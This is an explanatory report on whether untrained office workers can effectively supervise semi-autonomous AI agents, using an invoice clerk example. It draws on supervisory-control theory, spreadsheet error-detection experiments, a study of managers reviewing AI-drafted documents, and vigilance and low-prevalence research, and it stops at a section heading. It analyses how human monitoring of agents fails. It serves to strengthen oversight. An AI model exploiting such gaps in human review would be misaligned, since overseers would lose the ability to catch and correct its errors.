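# Can ordinary office workers supervise semi-autonomous software agents effectively?

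## What supervising a software agent asks of an office worker

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out many steps in other software to reach a goal. In an office it might open a supplier's email, read the bill, find the matching order, enter the amount in the accounting system and queue the payment. A semi-autonomous agent works alone for stretches, while a person sets the goal and can approve, stop or correct the work. Firms that hand office work to agents rely on the staff around them to catch mistakes. Those staff may know the work very well, but they were not hired to supervise software.

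For more than half a century, engineers and psychologists have studied people who watch machines, mostly in aircraft, power stations and factories. Their theory describes the job fairly precisely, though some parts of it apply to office work better than others.

### What office agents can do now

Older office automation, such as a payroll run or a spreadsheet macro, repeats steps that somebody wrote beforehand, so if it worked once it will probably work the same way again. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes how an agent differs: "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." The agent gets an instruction in ordinary language and generates its steps while it runs, depending on what it finds, so nobody can read through them in advance.

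How much an agent can do, or break, depends only partly on its language model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a model plus the software around it, which supplies the tools, memory, permissions and any pauses for approval. Some agents reach the accounting system through a programming interface, where each request has a fixed form that the system can check and record. Others look at screenshots and work the mouse and keyboard, which lets them use almost any office program, including old ones, but makes it harder to verify what a given click did. An agent with a clerk's login may be able to pay any supplier on the books, but Foster points out that this does not make every such payment authorised.

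The time horizon is the usual measure of how big a job an agent can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record from a group that tests AI agents, expresses it in human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that its measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, are unreliable, so it could no longer reliably measure the time horizons of the best agents.

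That figure may not apply directly to office work, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear success criteria that a program can score. METR found similar growth in other fields, though from different starting points, and worse performance on messier tasks. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would, so the horizon is not their running time, and Zhu and Cai warn against reading it as the time an agent can safely go unattended.

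How unevenly an agent performs may matter more to a supervisor than its average success rate. On tasks that take an expert between an hour and a half and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. Newer models can complete longer tasks, but if this pattern holds, the length of a task near the limit of an agent's ability is a poor guide to whether the agent will get it right.

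### The clerk and the 200 invoices

In this report, an ordinary office worker is an employee hired for the office work itself, with no training in software engineering, AI or system monitoring. Such a worker may know a great deal about the work (domain knowledge) without understanding the software. An accounts clerk with fifteen years in the job may know that one supplier always bills in two parts and that another tends to get its own tax rate wrong, but have no idea how the agent connects to the ledger.

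In an invented example, such a clerk supervises an agent that processes 200 supplier invoices a day and gets 2% of them, or four, wrong. The errors might be a bill entered twice, an amount with two digits swapped, a payment to a bank account that the supplier has closed, and a wrong tax code. None of the four triggers a warning, and on the screen they look just like the other 196.

The detection rate is the share of real errors that the supervisor catches. If the clerk finds three of the four errors, the detection rate is 75%. A false alarm is correct work that the supervisor flags as wrong. If the clerk also sends back ten of the 196 good invoices, the false alarms amount to about 5% of the good work, and only three of the thirteen invoices sent back contain errors.

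Errors caught and false alarms need to be considered together. A clerk who sends back all 200 invoices catches all four errors but raises 196 false alarms. A clerk who approves everything raises no false alarms but catches no errors. The second clerk is still right about 98% of the invoices, so overall accuracy is a bad measure of supervision when errors are rare.

The clerk also can't count on many days without errors. Zhu and Cai give the general rule that if an agent succeeds with probability *p* on one run, and failures are independent, it succeeds on *k* runs in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent that is right 98% of the time on each invoice would therefore get all 200 of a day's invoices right with probability 0.98<sup>200</sup>, a little under 2%, or about once in eleven working weeks.

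### Sheridan's five roles

The engineer Thomas Sheridan calls this kind of job supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine that does the moment-to-moment work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to an analogy with a boss and staff in an office. The boss gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the boss. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The simplest example in the paper is a lift operator who sees a late passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

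They divide the supervisor's work into five roles:

- Planning is deciding what to hand to the computer and when to stop it. The clerk might let the agent handle invoices under £5,000 from known suppliers and keep the rest.
- Teaching, which they call instructing, turns the plan into something the machine can carry out. In an office that means a typed request, a set of permissions and a list of exceptions.
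- Monitoring is watching the automatic work to see whether it is satisfactory, with small adjustments on the way. The clerk follows the agent's record of its steps or looks through the entries it has made.
- Intervening is breaking in: cancelling a payment, correcting an entry, taking a batch back to do by hand.
- Learning is using what happened to plan better. If the agent has tripped over credit notes all week, the clerk writes a rule about credit notes or keeps them out of its queue.

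The supervisor repeats these roles at different intervals. They make small adjustments constantly while monitoring, return to the instructions after intervening, and apply lessons to planning only at long intervals.

Most of the worry about office agents concerns monitoring them for errors, but a clerk who plans and teaches badly will have more errors to catch. Teaching an agent is also harder than it looks. A new colleague picks up the office's habits and can say whether they understand why something matters. An agent may do neither, according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), so the supervisor has to explain beforehand the reasons that an office normally leaves unsaid. For example, everyone in the accounts team may know to pay one supplier late because of a dispute, but the agent may well pay on time unless somebody has written that down.

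Baum and colleagues go further and doubt that monitoring can provide adequate supervision at all. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If the leader approves every reply, the agent saves little work, and if she looks only at overall patterns afterwards, she sees too little to know whether it kept a confidence or slighted a collaborator. They want people to put more of the effort in before the agent starts and after it finishes, with set conditions under which it must stop and hand over to a person. They offer a philosophical argument without experimental evidence, and their proposal leaves part of the clerk's problem unsolved, because somebody inspecting yesterday's 200 invoices still has to find the four.

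Researchers have observed some people supervising agents in practice, though not clerks. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced software developers work with coding agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then had them diagram how they supervised. The researchers expanded Sheridan's five roles to seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (saved instructions the agent can reuse). Sheridan did not list waiting and reviewing as separate roles. The developers left the execution to the agent, and a good part of their supervision was judging finished work.

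The clerk's day would probably look similar, since watching an agent type in 200 invoices is no better than typing them. But the participants had at least three years of development or research experience, and the researchers chose them partly because they could judge an agent's output critically. It is unclear whether the clerk can do this.

### How much the machine does

Supervision also depends on how much the machine does before a person has a say. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles when nobody could yet build a fully autonomous one, and they wanted to describe the levels between manual control and full automation. The table gives the scale in the condensed form usually cited now, with an invoice version of each level.

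| Level | What the computer does | With an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | The clerk enters the invoice unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every ledger account |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows three likely accounts |
| 4 | Recommends one | The agent proposes an account and the clerk enters it |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The agent posts the invoice after the clerk clicks "approve" |
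| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time | The agent posts it at 5 p.m. unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent posts it and sends a daily list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The agent posts it and the clerk can open a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it | The agent posts it and reports the cases it finds odd |
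| 10 | Acts with no reference to the person | The agent posts it and the clerk sees nothing |

Three kinds of office agent cover most of the useful range. A drafting assistant (level 4) proposes an entry for the clerk to make. An approval agent (level 5) prepares everything and then waits for the clerk to click. A delegated agent (level 7) posts the invoices itself and reports afterwards. Zhu and Cai divide agents in general into much the same three groups, which recommend actions, take reversible actions under approval, or act directly. An agent designed for level 7 is in effect running at level 8 if nobody opens the daily list.

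A single number doesn't show which parts of a task are automated, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. All three invoice agents automate the first two almost completely by reading the bill, extracting the amount and matching it to an order. They differ only in who decides and who posts.

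The approval agent is less safe than it looks, because the clerk controls the final decision but may not see mistakes made before it. Suppose the agent misreads £1,780 as £7,180 two stages before approval. The approval screen then shows £7,180 beside a supplier and an order number, and the clerk will see the mistake only by going back to the original bill or the order. A screen that shows only the agent's reading leaves out the evidence, which is the part the clerk is best able to check.

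### Why an office is not a cockpit

Sheridan and Hennessy list where supervisory control was used when they wrote: aircraft and spacecraft, ships and undersea vehicles, factory robots, and oil, chemical and power plants. Most of those settings differed from an accounts department in three ways.

Pilots and reactor operators go through selection, long training and simulator practice before anyone leaves them in charge, whereas an office clerk gets an agent with little more preparation than a software update involves. Sheridan and Hennessy thought experience mattered so much that they called experienced subjects "essential for research" on the topic. Much of this literature's account of human supervisors therefore describes people whose job was supervision and who had prepared for it.

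An office agent is also a different kind of machine. In Foster's comparison, an autonomous spacecraft follows a mission plan with contingency branches that engineers wrote in advance, and an automated trading system runs strategies that analysts defined, so an operator can learn what either might do. An office agent that can't find an order number might search old emails, use the number from a similar order or set up a new supplier record, and the clerk may never have seen it do any of these before. Its permissions limit what it can do, but the clerk can't study the possibilities within those limits ahead of time.

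A plant operator also has gauges and some automatic defences. In a nuclear plant, extreme abnormalities trigger the main safeguards electronically, and the operator takes over from there. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted a control system to give the supervisor the information needed for a decision and no more, in the clearest form, and to draw attention to trouble. An accounting system does little of this for an agent's mistakes. For example, the books still balance when an agent posts an invoice to the wrong account. Baum and colleagues make a related point, that the theory itself developed around physical systems with clear ground truth. It is clear whether a tank is overfull, but an accountant may have to think about whether a bill for roof work counts as a repair or an improvement.

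A clerk has some advantages over pilots and reactor operators in supervising automation. A pilot may have only seconds to respond to an error, while an invoice can usually wait until the next payment run, and a wrong entry is easier to reverse than a flying error. The clerk can open the original document, whereas a reactor operator cannot look inside the reactor. A clerk who used to process these invoices by hand also has experience of doing the agent's work.

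Supervising software agents is only partly like managing people. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports two studies of people working with parallel coding agents. Six participants described the work in terms of managing people, and some of the researchers among them matched agents to tasks much as they would assign research assistants. But managing people also depends on relationships and mutual accountability, which an agent does not share. Many clerks have never managed anyone, and whether management training makes people better at supervising agents is still an open question.

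### Five premises

When a firm puts the agent in and keeps the clerk on to watch it, it is assuming that the clerk will catch the errors. That claim rests on five premises:

1. The clerk pays attention. When a wrong invoice goes by, the clerk is looking, even if it is the 170th of the day and the last fifty were fine.
2. The clerk checks instead of assuming. Reading the agent's summary is not a check. Comparing it with the bill or the order is.
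3. The clerk can recognise an error. With the right documents open, the clerk can tell that the tax code is wrong.
4. The clerk has the time. At two minutes an invoice, checking all 200 takes six hours and forty minutes.
5. The clerk keeps the skill. Somebody who no longer processes invoices must still know what a bad one looks like, a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation".

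To catch a wrong invoice, the clerk has to pay attention to it, check it and recognise the error. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the clerk does each of these nine times out of ten and that the three are independent. The clerk then catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the errors, or 73%, and roughly one wrong invoice a day gets through. If each rate is only seven out of ten, the clerk catches 34%, and about two-thirds of the wrong invoices go out recorded as checked by a person. The clerk's time and skill affect all three rates. A rushed afternoon can lower them within hours, whereas a loss of skill might take months to show.

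## How well office workers catch errors in ordinary documents

Experiments on people checking each other's work give a baseline for a clerk supervising a software agent. One person working alone catches between 40% and 65% of the errors in spreadsheets, budgets and job descriptions. The participants knew they were supposed to find mistakes and had nothing else to do, so there is no obvious reason to expect a clerk who fits the checking around other work to do better.

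### Eight errors in a spreadsheet

Much of the evidence comes from Raymond Panko, a University of Hawaii researcher who studies spreadsheet errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko reported an experiment in which 60 undergraduates studying management information systems inspected a spreadsheet with eight deliberately planted errors. They worked alone first, then went over it again in groups of three, and Panko tried to keep them from rushing. They caught 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups.

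When the groups met, they found no new errors and only pooled those their members had already found separately. If three people each have a 63% chance of catching an error, and their chances are independent, at least one of them catches it with probability 1 − 0.37<sup>3</sup>, or 95%. The groups fell well short of that, probably because some errors are hard for everybody. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), students corrected a spreadsheet alone, and pooling the corrections of every possible trio gave an average of 81%, similar to the groups' result. A second or third checker therefore helps, but by less than if each checker's chance of catching an error were independent.

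People also miss some kinds of error more than others. Panko sorts spreadsheet errors into mechanical slips such as a mistyped number, logic errors such as a wrong formula, and omissions. According to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), the students caught omissions much less often than the other two. In the clerk's case, the agent might enter only one of two bills attached to a supplier's email. The clerk will find swapped digits and wrong tax codes by comparing every entry with its bill, but will miss the second bill because it has no entry.

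Knowing the work seems to help people catch errors a little. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, which Panko (2007) describes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, participants caught 56% of the errors. Certified public accountants caught slightly more than business students did, while people with spreadsheet experience caught no more than people without it. This is mildly encouraging for a clerk who understands invoices but not software. Panko also writes that individual programmers inspecting real code typically catch fewer than half of the errors.

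Office workers may well catch fewer errors than people in laboratory studies. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008), which applies research on human error to spreadsheets, reports that one person inspecting alone usually finds 50% to 60% of errors, and fewer when inspecting faster. Most offices don't inspect spreadsheets this way. Instead, a colleague looks the spreadsheet over to see whether the figures seem reasonable, and Panko found no evidence that this removes many errors or even catches the most serious ones.

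On the other hand, a spreadsheet is harder to check than an invoice. The clerk has the supplier's bill to compare the invoice with, but a formula often has no independent right answer, which software testers call the oracle problem. Errors planted for an experiment may also be easier or harder to see than natural ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) criticises earlier spreadsheet experiments for planting errors without properly basing them on how often each type occurs and how visible it is. The 63% is therefore a rough guide to what the clerk would catch, and it could be too high or too low.

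False alarms can introduce errors as well as waste time. In another experiment that Panko describes, Galletta and colleagues (2005) had students write with or without a grammar checker. The students who used it made more grammatical errors because they often accepted wrong suggestions. Likewise, a clerk who doubts a correct invoice may introduce an error by changing it.

### Managers with 20 minutes and five documents

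An experiment from January 2026 comes closer to the clerk's situation, because some participants believed they were checking an AI's work. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, then invited them back about a week later to review some documents. Emma Wiles is at Boston University, and her three co-authors work for the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. The paper's example of an AI agent, which is invented but closely resembles the clerk's, reads invoices, matches them to orders and prepares them for a manager's approval.

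Of those surveyed, 857 managers returned, and the researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check. The remaining 813 each had 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets, and they could highlight, flag and comment on anything that looked wrong. The accuracy figures cover the 713 who submitted a review.

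The paper measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is another name for the detection rate. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that landed on real errors. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low, so a manager can't score well by flagging every line or by flagging only one obvious error.

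Among managers who believed that they had made the drafts with an AI tool, the mean F1 was 0.48. It is easy to misread this as 48% of the errors. Mean recall was 0.41, so they caught 41%, and mean precision was 0.70, which means that about three flags in ten were false alarms. (Putting those two averages into the formula gives 0.52. The researchers scored each manager separately and then averaged the scores, which gives a slightly different number.)

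F1 also depends on how common errors are, so it is hard to apply to the clerk. The clerk who caught three of the four wrong invoices and sent back ten good ones had a far better detection rate than the managers, but would score only 0.35. This is because correct invoices far outnumber wrong ones, which lowers precision to 0.23.

Nearly half the participants were directors or vice presidents, a fifth were executives, and about 60% had a graduate degree. About seven in ten reviewed other people's work at least several times a week, so they were practised reviewers, though perhaps not at reading line by line. A clerk who handles invoices all day might be better than a finance director at spotting a wrong tax code, but we can't tell from this experiment. The 41% also doesn't show that managers are worse checkers than Panko's students, because the documents, the errors and the time allowed were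 all different.

The managers were also poor judges of how well they had done. In the AI-tool group, their average confidence in signing off the documents was about 3.5 out of 5. The researchers then asked whether they wanted somebody else to review the documents too, and 98% said yes when this was free.

In a second version, managers who asked for another review won three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who did not ask kept the tickets they had. Only 45% asked this time, though probably more should have, since the average detection rate was 41%. Only 58% made the choice that fitted their actual performance, which is not much better than chance. A firm that lets its reviewers decide when they need another review is relying on a judgement that these experienced managers often got wrong.

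### Calling the agent an employee

The experiment mainly tested whether people check less carefully when they think of an AI as a colleague. Managers in the same field all saw the same documents, but the researchers gave each manager one of three accounts of where the drafts came from. One group read that they had used an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The last group read the same about Alex, a human employee.

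On average, the label made no detectable difference to accuracy. Mean F1 in the AI-employee group was within half a percentage point of the AI-tool group's, and given the margin of error, the true effect could be up to about four points in either direction. The human label made no difference either.

The result that got attention comes from the 23% of surveyed managers who said that their organisation already lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. Among these managers, the AI-employee label lowered mean F1 from 0.44 to about 0.37, a relative fall of 16%. They caught about 30% of errors instead of 37%. They did not do worse when the draft supposedly came from a human employee.

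The researchers also asked the managers to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system. The AI-employee label led managers in the subgroup to give themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI about 8 more. In the version with stakes, the label also raised requests for further review from 50% to about 72%.

In an interview with Dunham (2026), *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explained the shift by comparing AI to a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think that they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think that Steve made it. An AI can't lose its job or its bonus, though, so it doesn't really take on the responsibility it seems to. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, described the extra requests for review as "passing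 the buck" in Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*.

That may be a little harsh. The managers in the subgroup had caught fewer errors, so more of them were right to ask for help, and by the paper's measure the label improved the match between their requests and their performance by about 17 points. Nobody carried out the second review, so it is unknown whether the help would have made up for the weaker checking. Panko's results for groups suggest that it would recover some of the missed errors, though not the ones that everybody finds hard.

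The subgroup result is provisional. If the subgroup's share of the final sample was the same as in the survey, it contained about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign managers to firms. Firms with agents on their charts were larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers tended to be less senior. The researchers checked daily AI use, the technology industry and company size, and none of them explained the pattern. The difference between the two kinds of firm is statistically significant at the usual 5% level for accuracy, but only at the looser 10% level for accountability.

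The reported size of the effect varies a little, and some accounts omit the subgroup. The March version of the paper gives 16%, as does Dunham's article on a July version. Heil's late-November blog post, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, describes a newer version with 17% fewer errors detected, in which the researchers call the passing on of responsibility a "hot potato" effect. Heil adds that the subgroup comparison was not the primary one they had preregistered. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article, gives 18% and attributes it to managers in general. Rogelberg's article in *Fortune* also leaves out the subgroup. Some of the variation may come from switching between F1 and the number of errors caught, since the March figures imply a fall of about 19% in the latter. BCG's summary suggests that the label affects everyone, but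 the experiment found no effect for the managers as a whole.

The researchers advise firms to give each agent a human owner who answers for its mistakes, and to set minimum standards for review. They didn't test either measure, but both are easy to adopt. A firm that lists an agent on its organization chart should at least tell the clerk who will be held responsible for a wrong payment.

### When checking pays for itself

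A detection rate alone can't show whether a clerk who catches only half of the errors is worth having as a checker. One reasonable definition is that supervision is effective if it saves more than it costs, and by that definition the same clerk can be effective with one agent but not with another.

Returning to the 200 invoices a day, we assume that the clerk catches half of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. Checking takes 300 minutes, or a minute and a half per invoice, a bit faster than the two minutes assumed earlier. The clerk's time costs $0.60 a minute. Each false alarm takes another ten minutes to sort out, and each missed error costs the firm $400. All these figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the cost of fixing the errors the clerk catches.

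The table's error rates of 2% and 0.1% are plausible. Panko reports that people who build spreadsheets leave errors in 2% to 5% of formulas, and that programmers start with a similar rate and reduce it to between 0.1% and 0.3% of lines through several rounds of testing.

| Per day | 2% of invoices wrong | 0.1% of invoices wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 4 | 0.2 (one a week) |
| Cost of checking | $180 | $180 |
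| Cost of false alarms | $59 | $60 |
| Total cost of review | $239 | $240 |
| Errors caught | 2 | 0.1 (one every two weeks) |
| Losses avoided | $800 | $40 |
| Result | Gain of $561 | Loss of $200 |

In general, with *n* invoices, an error rate *e*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, full review pays when

*n* × *e* × *d* × (cost of a missed error) > (cost of checking) + *n* × (1 − *e*) × *f* × (cost of a false alarm)

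With the clerk's figures, the two sides are equal at an error rate of about 0.6%, or roughly six wrong invoices a week.

This result depends more on the error rate than on the clerk's skill. At a 2% error rate, review would pay for itself even if the clerk caught only 15% of the errors. At 0.1%, it would lose money even if the clerk caught every one, because the errors cost only $80 a day in total and checking costs three times as much. The table's assumption that the clerk catches half the errors is also generous at 0.1%, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect).

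Review can save more than it costs and still leave large losses. At a 2% error rate, the clerk cuts the daily loss from errors from $1,600 to $800, which still adds up to about $200,000 over a working year. Adding checkers may not be worth the cost. If three clerks improved on one as much as Panko's groups did, from 63% to 83%, they would catch 0.8 more errors a day, worth $320. The two extra clerks would cost $360 in checking time, before counting any false alarms. An agent that made half as many errors would prevent the same losses as the clerk's review, without the five hours of checking each day.

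If a rare error could be ruinous, $400 is too low an estimate of the average cost of an error. Suppose the agent gets 0.1% of invoices wrong, and one error in 250 sends $1 million to a fraudster. At 50 errors a year, such a payment happens about once every five years. The average cost of an error rises from $400 to about $4,400, so the clerk's review avoids $440 of losses a day and produces a net gain of $200 a day instead of a net loss of $200.

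But that is an average over many years, and a firm might not survive its first $1 million loss. If the clerk catches half of these errors too, the firm should expect one every ten years instead of every five, which is still not safe. The result also depends heavily on the one-in-250 figure, which few firms could estimate confidently because most will never have seen such an error. But firms often know which payments are large enough to ruin them. A firm can have the clerk check all of those carefully and only a sample of the rest, which takes much less time than checking all 200 invoices with the same care.

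## Staying attentive when errors are rare

People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they have just started looking. This is called the prevalence effect. Both cast doubt on the assumption that the clerk is paying attention when a wrong invoice appears, but the prevalence effect is probably the bigger problem for someone who reviews finished work.

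### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared as small blips on a screen. The operators were thoroughly trained and had obvious reasons to care, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated the problem in the laboratory.

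In two-hour sessions, Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

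In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in participants' vigilance. Urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect, so a memo asking clerks to stay alert would probably do little.

People do worse when signals are faint, brief, rare or unpredictable. The number of harmless events they must inspect each minute may matter most. At a faster pace, they detect fewer signals and their performance declines more steeply, even when signals make up the same share of events. The evidence on complicated displays is mixed. In one experiment with three displays, performance began to decline with the first signal. In others with 6 to 36 sources, it declined little or not at all over several hours, although observers missed signals throughout.

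### Unable to tell, or unwilling to report

A falling detection rate can mean that people have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or that they want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these by using false alarms as well as detections. If *H* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

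where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is how well the person can tell the two apart. The criterion, *c*, is how strict they are about reporting.

Suppose that in the morning the clerk catches 75% of wrong invoices and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, which gives a *d′* of 2.3 and a *c* of 0.5. By the afternoon the clerk catches only 50%. If the clerk still flags 5% of good invoices, *d′* has fallen to 1.6, a loss of sensitivity. But if false alarms have also fallen, to 1%, *d′* is still 2.3 and *c* has risen to 1.2. The clerk can tell good invoices from bad as well as before, but now sends back only those that look clearly wrong. Asking for the doubtful ones too would raise the detection rate again, but would also produce more false alarms. It would help much less if the clerk had become worse at telling good invoices from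 bad.

Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about which of these explains the decrement. In a 1979 experiment, Parasuraman had people listen for target sounds for 45 minutes. Detections and false alarms both fell in every version of the task, as they would if listeners had become stricter about what they reported as a target. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute, and listeners had to compare each one with their memory of earlier ones. In a 1995 meta-analysis, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of the conditions, across many kinds of task.

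Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of this loss of sensitivity could be a statistical artefact. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. If they become stricter about what they report, their detections fall but their false alarms can hardly drop, which looks like lost sensitivity. The researchers asked participants to pick out four-legged animals from a stream of words and, for some participants, included other animals as tempting wrong answers. When the researchers compared only the targets with these tempting words, sensitivity no longer fell, but participants still became stricter.

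People may also stop looking for short periods, during which they report neither real errors nor false ones. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites McCarley and colleagues (2026), who found changes in the criterion, in these lapses and in guessing, but not in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think sensitivity could decline in some kinds of task. During a lapse, the clerk might click "approve" on an unread invoice, which leaves the same record as a careful approval.

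### Exhausted or bored

One family of theories attributes lapses in attention to overload, because continuous watching uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover. In support, *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which performance declined more when people also had to hold more in working memory. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that people also find these tasks tiring and stressful, which early theories based on low arousal could not explain.

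The opposite view is that people's minds wander because watching is too dull to hold their attention. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 undergraduates a ten-minute online task and interrupted them to ask about their thoughts. Performance declined as thoughts about other things became more frequent. Ten minutes seems too short for the task to have exhausted them. Lupiáñez and colleagues also report that raising people's motivation and interest reduces both mind-wandering and the decline in performance, so the participants must have had some attention left.

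A compromise between these two views, called resource control, holds that people keep their mental resources but gradually lose control over where they direct them. The cause matters in practice because the remedy for exhaustion is shorter sessions, while the remedy for boredom is more interesting work. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory is enough and that the causes probably vary with the person and the task.

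Detection may also decline over time partly because people learn how rare signals are. In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people tended to report too many signals at first, then cut back until their reports roughly matched the true number. A break might refresh a tired clerk, but the clerk would still expect nearly every invoice to be fine.

### What people miss when targets are rare

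In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images, somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. They could look at each image for as long as they liked, so a time limit did not cause the misses.

After a long run of images without a target, people stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how searchers look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare, and how both detections and false alarms fall. Searchers are also more likely to look directly at a rare target and dismiss it.

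Experience does not seem to eliminate the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. Some evidence points the other way. For example, a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease.

Fleck and Mitroff present the strongest challenge in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people often saw the target just after pressing the wrong key, so they had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer.

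| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When participants could correct their answers, the differences between the three rates were no longer statistically significant. But they took less than three seconds per image on average, and people working that fast will often press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and so probably make few such mistakes. The clerk spends a minute and a half on each invoice, which is about the radiologists' pace. An "undo" button would be useful to a clerk who approved an invoice every three seconds.

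Working more slowly may not be enough by itself. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection of rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This method also raised false alarms.

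Mind-wandering may link the prevalence effect to the vigilance decrement. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from 60 members of the public who each searched for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in 10% of searches for some participants and 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind-wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The researchers don't claim that it accounts for the whole effect, because the competing statistical models fitted almost equally well. They assigned prevalence at random but could not assign mind-wandering, so the study can't establish that mind-wandering caused the misses.

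Feedback may matter as well, and office workers get little of it. The clerk may learn of a missed error weeks later, when a supplier complains, or never. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared searches with targets present 80% and 20% of the time. The 106 people who were told after each search whether they were right missed more targets when targets were rarer. The 98 people who got no feedback did not reliably miss more, but they did raise more false alarms. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and become more willing to report one.

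This result is hopeful for offices, but it may not hold at the error rates the clerk faces, because a target that appears in one search out of five is hardly rare. Fleck and Mitroff also gave no feedback, as did Dewis and colleagues, and both groups found more misses when targets were rarer.

### From four wrong invoices a day to one a week

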